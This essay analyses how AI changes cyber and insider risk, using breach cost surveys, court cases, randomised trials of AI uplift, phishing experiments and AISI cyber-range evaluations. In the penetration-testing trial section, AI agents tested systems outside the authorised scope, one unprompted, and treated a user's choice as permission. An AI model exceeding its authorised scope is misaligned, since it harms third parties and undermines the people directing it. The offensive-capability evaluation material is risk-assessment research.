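The best-known figure for the cost of insiders comes from the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). DTEX, a company that sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study. The researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and put the average cost at $19.5 million per organisation per year:

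| Type of incident | Incidents per organisation | Cost per incident | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malice | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The definition is very broad. In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, the institute's founder, Larry Ponemon (2026), describes an insider incident as one that diminishes an organisation's core data, networks or systems, including attacks by outsiders who steal an employee's credentials. Leaving out credential theft reduces the total to $15 million. An incident can also count without disclosing any data. Ponemon lists forgetting to install software updates among the ways negligent staff create risk. On that reading, all four of the insurer's original problems (the unpatched server, the clerk's password, the open data store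 and the claims handler) are insider risks.

Like IBM's cost study, the survey covers only organisations already affected, in this case by at least one material insider event, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such events are among organisations in general. If one in five comparable organisations has such an event in a given year and the rest lose nothing, the average loss across all of them is $3.9 million, compared with $9.8 million if one in two does.

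Other surveys have included unaffected organisations. *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which keeps the case collection, charts American surveys from 2004 to 2018. In each, between about a third and just over half of organisations reported an insider incident. Some of those incidents were probably trivial, so the share with a material incident should be lower.

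Insurance claims are another reason to treat Ponemon's figures with caution. Ponemon's participants with fewer than 500 staff spent an average of $8.9 million a year on insider incidents. In Verizon's insurance data, the median loss for companies with revenue under $25 million was $38,000 per claim. The first figure is an annual average and the second is a median per claim, but the gap is still enormous. Ponemon's figure may be higher partly because it includes lost productivity, overhead and the software used to respond to incidents. Technology makes up 30 per cent of the cost, so a company that buys more monitoring software may appear to have a more expensive insider problem.

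The published counts are also inconsistent. The study covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, or about 21 each, but the averages for the three types add up to 25.4. Perhaps each average covers only the organisations that had that type of incident, in which case the total is too high. With 21 incidents at the same average cost, the yearly figure would be about $16 million.

IBM's study is probably a better source for the harm from a malicious insider breach. Cyberhaven, a data-security company, reports that malicious insider attacks cost $4.92 million each in the 2025 edition, more than six times the cost per malicious incident in the DTEX study. The Ponemon Institute did the research for both. The most likely reason for the difference is that IBM's study covers breaches, while the DTEX study includes incidents in which nobody outside received any data.

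If an organisation has a 0.07 per cent chance each year of a malicious-insider breach costing $4.92 million, its expected loss is about $3,300 a year. The DTEX study's figure of $4.7 million is about 1,400 times as large. The lower figure depends on an assumed breach rate and includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The two figures describe different events at different kinds of organisation.

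In Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, DTEX's chief technology officer, Raj Koo, credits a policy of auditing and educating staff with cutting the time to contain an incident from 81 to 67 days. Those figures are averages for all participants in two successive editions of the study, so the difference could reflect better practice, a change in who took part, or both.

### What convicted insiders did

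Court cases are better evidence of how insiders behave. The CERT Division of the Software Engineering Institute has collected them since 2001. The CERT Guide to Insider Threat's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* describes an earlier version of the database, with more than 700 cases. The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) reports over 3,000, all ending in a conviction or a finding of liability. The researchers code technical facts, such as how the data left, and behavioural ones, such as what was happening in the person's working life.

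Dismissal was a stressor in 375 incidents and resignation in 245, far more than an internal change of position (55), a merger or acquisition (43) or new financial problems (33). A court file may omit a stressor, so these counts are better for ranking stressors than for calculating percentages. The most common worrying behaviour was going to work for a competitor, in 89 incidents.

The methods were mostly simple. Insiders took data by email in 141 incidents, on removable media in 90, on paper in 80, over the web in 61 and by word of mouth in 42. AI cannot add much to the theft of printed documents. Saboteurs most often modified critical data (135 incidents) or deleted it (91), and inserted malicious code in only 42. Nearly all of these incidents happened before useful language models existed, so the collection gives a reasonable picture of what insiders do without AI.

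The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 people, most of whom faced charges in US federal criminal courts. Outsiders recruited or induced 14 per cent of them, and 21 per cent colluded with at least one outsider. Only 4.6 per cent showed signs of being disgruntled, though two thirds of that group committed sabotage.

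These percentages cover only people who got caught, since a case enters the collection only if the employer discovers it and takes it to the authorities or to court, and the case succeeds. A manager who emails client records to herself will hardly ever appear, although people like her account for most of Verizon's misuse breaches. The collection also cannot show what share of insiders escape detection.

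### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

In May 2025, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told the US securities regulator that criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customer information from systems they used for their jobs. The criminals wanted names and account details so that they could pose as Coinbase and talk customers into handing over their money. They did not get customers' passwords or the keys that control their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay. The company's preliminary estimate of the cost, including reimbursing customers, was $180 million to $400 million.

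The theft itself needed no AI, since the support workers could already open the records. AI might have helped before the theft, in finding workers who would take a bribe, and afterwards, in holding convincing conversations with a long list of customers. Each conversation took time, so an AI that could write or speak to many customers at once would increase the harm from the same stolen list. In the formula, this raises the harm per success, which a test of whether AI helps people break into systems would not measure.

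AI could also make it easier to recruit insiders through bribery or blackmail. One of Verizon's contributors monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that about one employee in 500, which would be about 540 people, had used a work machine to view material that could expose them to coercion, such as extremist or exploitative content. Criminals could find vulnerable staff more easily by using AI to search leaked personal data, but they would still have to approach each one and risk being reported.

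The court data put a rough limit on the effect of AI-assisted recruitment. If outsiders recruit 14 per cent of malicious insiders, and AI doubles the number they recruit without affecting anyone else, the total number of malicious insiders rises by 14 per cent. This limit depends on data from 2019 or earlier, mainly from American courts. The recruited share could be much higher at outsourced support desks.

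### Sabotage after a dismissal

The Akhter case is unusual because it includes a record of what an insider allegedly asked an AI. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington, D.C., company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. The Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, from May 2026, gives the prosecutors' account from Sohaib's trial.

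On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through a government website that their employer maintained. Sohaib found it with a database query, and someone then used it to get into that person's email. When the company learned of Sohaib's earlier conviction, it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. Over the next few hours, they deleted about 96 databases of government information.

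PC Gamer's *Two men have been arrested for attempting to destroy government databases* gives the timing from the court document. Sohaib lost his job at about 4:50 in the afternoon, and Muneeb deleted the first database six minutes later. At 4:59 Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the logs on database servers after deleting databases, and at 5:44 he asked how to clear them on a server version of Windows. The Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, from December 2025, places the first question about a minute after he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database.

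Prosecutors have alleged but not proven that Muneeb asked the questions, and the announcement of his brother's conviction does not mention them. Even if prosecutors are right, AI contributed very little, because the deletions had already begun when he asked the first question and a search engine could have told him how to clear Windows logs. The questions may have hurt him, since investigators could quote them and give the minute he asked each one.

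A better answer might still have mattered in another case. Clearing the logs could have delayed the investigation or made it harder to prove who was responsible, though it would not have changed how much data was lost. AI that hides traces well could also increase the number of attempts, if more people think they can get away with it. Cases that ended in court don't provide a good way to measure this effect.

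Much of the harm here came from an incident rather than a breach. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all the freedom-of-information requests they had received between 14 and 18 February. However, the stolen password and the tax information on at least 450 people that Muneeb allegedly copied were part of a breach. Whatever AI the brothers had, the company's most useful precaution would have been to cut off all their access to its systems before the meeting.

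### North Korean IT workers

Some insiders get their jobs by deception. North Korean IT workers apply for remote posts using stolen identities, and accomplices in the employer's country look after the company laptops so that the workers seem to be local. They become insiders when the employer gives them real accounts.

Verizon's analysts estimate that these workers have used about 15,000 possible stolen identities, typically three to five each at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though the analysts say only "low thousands" and stress the uncertainty. In 2025 the workers mainly targeted programming jobs, especially in web development and blockchain software, with some movement towards human resources and marketing. Most of the activity investigators uncovered was aimed at collecting salaries for the North Korean state. Verizon did not have enough data to confirm suggestions that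 the workers also let state hackers into their employers' systems. An estimate of breaches should therefore not count every such hire as a breach.

North Korean impostors are hard to spot, partly because their logins are real and their work may be good. Several specialists told Verizon's team that some of the impostors had been among their employers' best recent hires. Mandiant reports that the median time before discovery in its North Korean worker cases was 122 days, compared with 14 days across all its investigations. The 122-day figure leaves out workers whom nobody has discovered yet.

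AI could plausibly write a convincing employment history for an application, alter a face or voice in a video interview, and do enough of the programming for one person to hold more jobs. Suppose 4,000 workers hold four jobs each. If AI lets each of them hold a fifth job, the total rises from 16,000 to 20,000 jobs without any new workers. This increase is volume uplift, and it could be larger than any improvement in the chance of passing a single interview.

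However, the best of these workers could evidently already do the job. Each extra job needs another identity and a place to keep another laptop, and the accomplices who look after the laptops can be arrested. If an employer insists on meeting new staff in person, better fake video loses most of its benefit. The baseline for this group includes a working organisation of people and equipment, and AI replaces only some of it.

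### Theft before leaving

The insurer's claims handler is closer to the typical insider who steals data. Verizon describes financially motivated insiders who take data to a new employer or use it to start a competing business, and the thefts in the court cases also happened around the time of a resignation. Whether AI helps the claims handler depends on how the insurer's system works.

If the system has an export button that a departing employee can use, he can take all 40,000 customer files in a few minutes and AI adds nothing. If it shows only one customer at a time and he copies 60 files a day, he gets 600 files in the ten working days of his notice period. An AI coding assistant could write him a script that opens and saves every file, so that he leaves with about 67 times as much data. AI would then greatly increase the harm from a successful theft, although he was already likely to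 succeed without it.

A programmer could have written that script before AI, so AI mainly helps staff with access but few technical skills, who are the majority. The script's speed could also expose the thief, because copying 40,000 files in an afternoon might set off an alarm if the insurer has one, while copying sixty a day looks like normal work. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with access to sensitive data when they resign or lose their jobs, and reports that this simple check has caught numerous breaches. It would probably catch the script more easily than the manual copying.

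A company's own AI assistant could cause a different problem. Many employees have permission to open files they don't know exist, because someone shared a folder too widely years ago. An assistant that searches everything a user may open could find those files in response to an ordinary question. The employee's access has not changed, but they no longer need to know where to look. The best defence is to correct the permissions, which owners of cloud systems tend to do slowly.

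### Staff who put data into chatbots

The effect of AI on insiders is easiest to observe among people who mean no harm. In Verizon's data from data-loss-prevention software, which flags sensitive information as it leaves a company, sending data to unauthorised AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action in 2025, and its share had quadrupled in a year. The share of employees who regularly used AI rose from 15 to 45 per cent, and 67 per cent of users accessed AI services on work computers through accounts their employer did not provide. They submitted source code more often than any other kind of data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 per cent of the policy violations.

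Help Net Security lists legal papers, system diagrams and strategic plans among the things employees type into public chatbots. Meeting assistants also produce transcripts that may contain personal data or confidential discussions, even when employees paste nothing in.

Counting every file that employees paste into a chatbot as marginal risk would overstate that risk, for three reasons. Some of these employees would otherwise have sent the same file to a private email account or an online translation service. Many of these events break a company rule but are not breaches, because nobody at the AI provider reads the data, even if the provider has no right to it. The average harm is also probably small, though a leak at a popular provider could affect thousands of companies at once.

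The cost surveys cannot yet separate out this effect. In the DTEX study, the annual cost of negligence rose from $8.8 million to $10.3 million per organisation between 2024 and 2025, while the use of AI at work spread quickly. If AI caused the entire increase, it added $1.5 million per organisation, but its contribution could be far smaller. These figures also use Ponemon's broad definition and cover only organisations that had an insider event.

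AI agents, which carry out tasks with their own access, further complicate the definition. An agent might email a confidential file to the wrong person, just as a careless employee might. Help Net Security reports that only a small share of the surveyed organisations treat such agents as equivalent to human insiders. Unless investigators agree on how to classify these cases, they will record some as staff errors, some as software faults and some not at all.

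### Undetected insiders and very large losses

Larry Ponemon, quoted by Cyberhaven, says a clever insider can hide the crime "for months, for years, sometimes forever". IBM's 2025 figures show that breaches by malicious insiders took an average of 260 days to identify and contain, but that average also covers only breaches that were discovered. Ransomware victims learn of the attack when they receive a ransom demand, whereas in the claims handler's case the only sign may be that the new employer starts winning customers.

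Unequal detection can distort the shares considerably. Suppose the records include 20 per cent of malicious insider breaches and 90 per cent of all others. Verizon's 300 or so malicious cases would then represent about 1,500, and their share of breaches would be nearly 6 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but malicious insider breaches seem very likely to be detected less often than others.

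This also makes changes in the records hard to interpret. Privilege misuse fell from nearly 8 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to 3.4 per cent in the 2026 edition. Verizon's team attributes some of the decline to changes in who contributes data, and bulk collection from extortion campaigns has added many external breaches to the total. Better concealment by insiders would also lower the share. If AI cut the proportion of insider thefts that employers discover from 50 to 40 per cent, the recorded number would fall by a fifth even if the real number stayed the same.

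Very large losses are a separate difficulty because a small sample will usually miss them. Coinbase's estimate equals the cost of 37 to 81 average malicious insider breaches in IBM's study. Suppose one malicious insider breach in 1,000 costs $300 million. Those breaches would add $300,000 to the average cost, but a survey of 100 malicious insider breaches would have a 90 per cent chance of including none of them. If AI doubled their frequency, the average would rise by another $300,000, and the same survey would still have an 82 per cent chance of including none.

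## Controlled trials of people with and without AI

Breach records and court cases show what happened, but analysts have to guess what would have happened without AI. A randomised trial tests this by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose who may use AI, and give everyone the same task. Random assignment spreads skill and patience roughly evenly between the groups, so a difference in results too big to be luck can be attributed to the AI.

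Weaker designs leave open other explanations for the results. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both a search engine and the company's Llama 3 405b model. Someone who did better in the second hour may have been helped by the model, an hour's practice or an easier challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges. The AI helped experienced teams a good deal, while less skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But the teams chose their own category, and beginners who enter with an AI agent may differ in other ways from beginners who don't.

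In the marginal-risk formula, a trial helps estimate the probability of success and, from the time participants take, the number of attempts each attacker could make. It cannot measure how many people AI draws into crime, because the researchers decide how many take part. It also does not measure the harm from a successful attack, because nobody loses any data. The uplift is an average over everyone who had access to AI, so volunteers who barely use it still count in the AI group and lower its result.

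### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial from the American research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, worked on challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half could use AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

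The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an attack from its first step to its last. AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Almost everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped them with every task. This may increase the number of attackers more than their success rate. With AI, a beginner who would have given up after 20 minutes keeps going, but he still fails if the hardest step comes later in the chain.

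Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment because it covers only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have failed, their slow times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the speedup for stronger novices would be greater than 2.2 times.

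Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to help at least once. Of those, 40 per cent (about 16 people, or one in five of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The measured uplift is therefore for models that refused some requests.

### Why "not significant" is not "no uplift"

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. In a small trial, chance can produce very large differences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that RAND's participants were half novices and half technical, so that each combination of skill and AI access had about 39 people. Suppose also that 30 per cent of novices and 60 per cent of technical participants finished the easiest chain without AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true effects reasonably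 compatible with the results, would then be:

| Comparison on the easiest chain | Observed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift for novices | 18 points | −3 to +39 |
| Uplift for technical participants | 5 points | −16 to +26 |
| How much more novices gained | 13 points | −17 to +43 |

The first interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes an increase of 39 points. In the formula, the novices' chance of success could have fallen by a tenth or more than doubled, so a risk estimate that assumes "no uplift" ignores most of that range. The last row is a reason for caution about the claim that AI helps novices most. The claim is plausible, but groups of this size are weak evidence for it, and Aguirre and colleagues describe their own evidence on this point as limited.

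The same assumptions determine the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI raised novices' completion rate from 30 to 48 per cent, a trial with 39 novices in each group would miss the effect about six times in ten. Researchers usually aim to miss a real effect no more than two times in ten, which would take about 110 novices in each group. Detecting a five-point gain as reliably would take nearly 1,400 in each group.

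For the hard chains, a trial with 78 people using AI can barely distinguish a success rate of zero from one that would support a criminal business. A criminal who attacks thousands of companies can profit from a success rate of 2 per cent, the figure in the invented insurance example. If each of the 78 people had that chance of finishing, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them did.

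Counting the steps each volunteer completes gives more information than counting only completed attacks. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, compared novices who had AI-written code with novices who had only the internet. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who depends on other people's tools.) The 38 novices made 101 attempts across eight tasks. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (interval 0.16 to 1.71), which was a statistically significant gain. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, did not find a significant effect. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a person with the code would outdo one without it (interval 46 to 72), where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Both estimates favour the group with the code, and eight tasks are probably too few for the second analysis to reach significance.

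*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends the same approach in biology, with measurements at many points in a procedure instead of a single test of whether uplift occurred. The drawback for estimating breaches is that each extra step completed counts the same, however hard it is.

### Experienced testers with a coding agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller trial, found a much larger effect. It studied penetration testing, in which a company authorises people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them by experience, and randomly allowed one member of each pair to use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The AI was Claude Code, a program that can run commands itself, connected to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

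Experts checked each weakness that participants reported and awarded points for its severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who tested something outside the authorised scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Total out-of-scope actions | 505 | 8 |

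In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more confirmed weaknesses, although someone without AI had the highest overall score, 158. The experts rejected about 26 per cent of the candidate findings from participants with AI, compared with 19 per cent from those without it.

The third row matters most for data breaches, because valuable data usually sits inside the network. All 40 participants got into the outer part, where a company keeps its internet-facing servers, so AI could not raise the success rate there. The share who then moved further in rose from 15 per cent without AI to 65 per cent with it, a gain of 50 points with an interval of very roughly 20 to 70. A trial of 40 people is large enough to detect an effect of that size.

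That interval accounts for chance differences between people but not for differences between networks, because the trial used only one. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the inside, 12 got in through the same vulnerable application. If the network's designers had patched it, much of the gain might have disappeared. Two of the three people who got in without AI went through a network gateway, and nobody in the AI group succeeded that way. AI clearly quadrupled a skilled attacker's chance of getting from the edge of this network to its interior, but it would be rash to conclude that it would do the same on other networks.

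Several differences could explain why Yu and colleagues found so much more uplift than RAND. Their participants had penetration-testing experience, their tool could carry out an attack instead of just describing one, and their model was newer. Because the two trials differed in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

The out-of-scope testing is itself a risk. All participants knew which systems they were allowed to attack, and those using AI told it the limits. In one case the AI found another part of the network and began testing it without being told to. In another it suggested an unauthorised target, the participant picked that option from a list, and the AI treated the choice as permission. Four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505 out-of-scope actions, but the pattern remained when they and their partners were excluded, with 11 of 16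 people going out of scope with AI and 2 of 16 without it. A company that hires AI-assisted testers could therefore suffer an incident, or cause one at a supplier, with no criminal involved. Criminals have no authorised scope, but an AI that tests parts of the network they did not choose gives defenders more chances to notice them.

### Phishing experiments

Phishing is easier to study at realistic scale because researchers can send people emails and count who clicks. The result depends heavily on which emails they compare.

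Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. A generic phishing email got clicks from 12 per cent, an email by human experts from 54 per cent, emails that AI researched and wrote on its own from 54 per cent, and AI emails that a person had checked from 56 per cent. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training:

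| Study | Generic email | Personalised by AI | Written by people for their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

AI-personalised emails outperformed a generic email in both studies, by a factor of 4.5 in one and 2.6 in the other. Their results differ on whether AI matches a skilled person.

The two studies' results differ partly because of what the people wrote. In an earlier version of the first paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues explain that their experts used less information than the AI. The experts sent the same invitation to join a research project to the whole group of about 25, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person from what it had found online. In the larger study, people wrote individual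 emails by hand and did far better than the AI. The AI also differed between the studies. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model of 2024, whereas Czybik and colleagues used only open models on their own computers and the first five search results for each address. Czybik and colleagues regard their figure as a conservative lower bound.

The smaller study also could not have shown that AI matches human experts. With about 25 people in each group, identical observed click rates are compatible with a true difference of up to 28 percentage points in either direction. The researchers planned their sample to detect a large effect, and it was large enough to detect the 42-point gap between the AI emails and the generic one.

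Fluent writing alone seems to add little. Czybik and colleagues found that personalised emails had the same advantage over generic ones whether a person or an AI had written the generic ones. The gain comes from researching each target, which used to be too slow to do in bulk. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to gather the information and write an email by hand. Their AI system did both for about four cents per target, and the system in the larger study did so for three cents.

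Combining figures from the two studies gives a rough estimate of how many clicks an attacker could get. In an eight-hour day he could write 14 emails by hand and, at a click rate of 24.2 per cent, expect three or four clicks. For $100, he could send 3,300 AI-personalised emails and expect about 330. Comparing only the click rates in the larger study would miss this increase, because the rate for AI-personalised emails was less than half the rate for handwritten ones. Without AI, the attacker could already have sent 3,300 generic emails for next to nothing and got about 130 clicks, so AI adds about 200.

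Surveys can test details that would be unethical to try on real workplaces. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28 per cent with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Details that were wrong or out of place made people suspicious. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails less suspicious than samples of real phishing. These participants were rating emails, not going through a busy inbox, so the results are better for explaining why personalisation works than for estimating how often it does.

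### What a click leaves out

In most attacks, clicking a phishing link does not by itself give away a password, because the person may still stop at the login page. Even a stolen password does not guarantee access to the data. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers and a university's security team sent 9,129 employees simulated phishing emails, some written by GPT-4 and others by a communications professional. They recorded separately who clicked and who went on to enter information.

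The simulated emails also bypassed the university's filters, because the researchers were imitating an attacker who already controlled a colleague's account. According to the university's figures, only about one real phishing attempt in 20 got past its automatic defences. A trial that delivers every email cannot show whether AI helps more of them get past filters. In the Heiding study, the generic email also had to be delivered, so the researchers kept toning it down until email programs accepted it.

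Some omissions have the opposite effect. Only 60 of the 101 people in that study showed any sign of activity, such as claiming their gift card. Some of the others may never have seen the email, so the click rate among those who did could be higher. An attacker may also need only one person to fall for the message. For example, if each recipient independently had a 5 per cent chance of giving up a password, emailing 50 employees would give the attacker a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one. Better emails can add very little to the risk at a company that is already so exposed, which may be one reason why phishing's share of real breaches has stayed roughly flat.

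Click rates also don't measure whether employees report suspicious emails, which helps protect their colleagues. Francia and colleagues found that as the emails became more personal, the people who would not click became less likely to say they would report the message and more likely to say they would delete it. If real employees behave the same way, personalisation gives the attacker more time as well as more clicks.

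### From volunteers to criminals

A criminal who has no AI and cannot write an exploit can still buy a working password, rent a phishing kit or pay a more capable criminal for access. Volunteers in a trial's control group can do none of these, so trials tend to overstate the uplift from AI wherever criminals already have a good substitute for it. Trials may also understate the uplift, because a criminal can practise with the same AI for months and has far more to gain than Yu's participants, who had eight hours and were paid about $150.

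The practice systems are also easier than real ones in some respects, because their designers make sure that a way in exists and nobody is watching for intruders. RAND's researchers now argue that evaluations need active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, though such exercises cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

Four weeks after their trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), in which they gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two models available in April 2026. With little guidance and no expert knowledge from the user, it solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had solved in eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20. The trial's finding of little uplift on the hard chains therefore applies to the chatbots of 2025. *UK's Hardest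 AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026 newer models had beaten even the hardest practice network that the UK institute had built.

It is also getting harder to maintain a comparison group that works without AI. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience and found that 95 per cent had used AI for penetration testing in the past year. Taking AI away from such people measures how they cope without a familiar tool, and people who had never relied on it might do better.

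All the randomised trials of hacking described here compare AI with no AI. To measure what a new model adds to existing ones, researchers would have to give the control group an older model. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller, so the trial would need more volunteers to detect it. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting a five-point gain would take more than 2,700 volunteers. Even RAND's trial of 157 people ran from September to January.

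## Tests of what AI systems can do on their own

A trial with volunteers takes months to run, while a test of an AI system alone may take hours. Testers connect a model to software that lets it run commands, give the model a goal and a target, and see whether it succeeds. Analysts use the results to help estimate two parts of the marginal-risk formula: the probability of success and, from the cost of each attempt, how many attempts an attacker can afford. A score measures what the model can do. Because these tests have no comparison group, analysts have to work out separately how an attacker would have managed without the model to estimate what it adds.

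### What a score means

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, and Cybench is a well-known collection of them. The designers hide a flag, usually a random string of characters, in a target system, and the model has to use a weakness in the system to find it. The score is the percentage of attempts in which the model found the flag, and does not measure how often it would get into real companies. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, a puzzle usually has one target or a few, while a large company may have thousands of connected machines, and an intruder has to work out which ones are worth attacking. The designers of a puzzle also make sure that it can be solved.

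BountyBench uses flaws in real software and gives each a dollar value based on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. Scoring in dollars gives serious flaws more weight than trivial ones, but a bounty is the price of a report and doesn't measure the harm a flaw could do. A flaw that earned someone $5,000 could cost the software's users millions, or nothing if they have all installed the fix. Another weakness of tests built on published flaws is that the answers may be in a model's training data. Rodriguez and colleagues had new challenges written for their own tests to avoid this.

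FrontierCyber, a test from the security company Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to find one that nobody knew about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved and neither model solved any at the top level. Yet GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, some in widely used software. A single new flaw in popular software can expose thousands of companies, so a model can be dangerous even if it fails most of the test.

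The most realistic tests use simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several, which it describes as networks of machines and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain of steps that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Testers report either how many steps the model completed or how often it reached the end. The second figure is closer to what a breach requires, because an attacker who completes 22 of 32 steps may still have no data.

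Long chains of steps also make progress look sudden. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 95 per cent of the time and cannot retry, it completes the whole chain 19 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes the chain 72 per cent of the time, even though the two models would score almost the same on a puzzle test.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

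Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the company considered it too powerful for general release. In the formula, withholding a model reduces the number of actors who can use it, whatever the model's probability of success.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview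 could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment that the earlier one had failed to finish, so some of the improvement was probably real. A risk assessment of the April version would have been out of date by May, even though the model's name had not changed.

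AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By then the test was becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Sperisen and colleagues likewise suspect that the best models are close to solving all the puzzles, after which scores would no longer distinguish between them.

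AISI's answer was to build harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. It has no planted way in, and it follows many of the security practices that experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help:

| Network | Model | Attacks finished |
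|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

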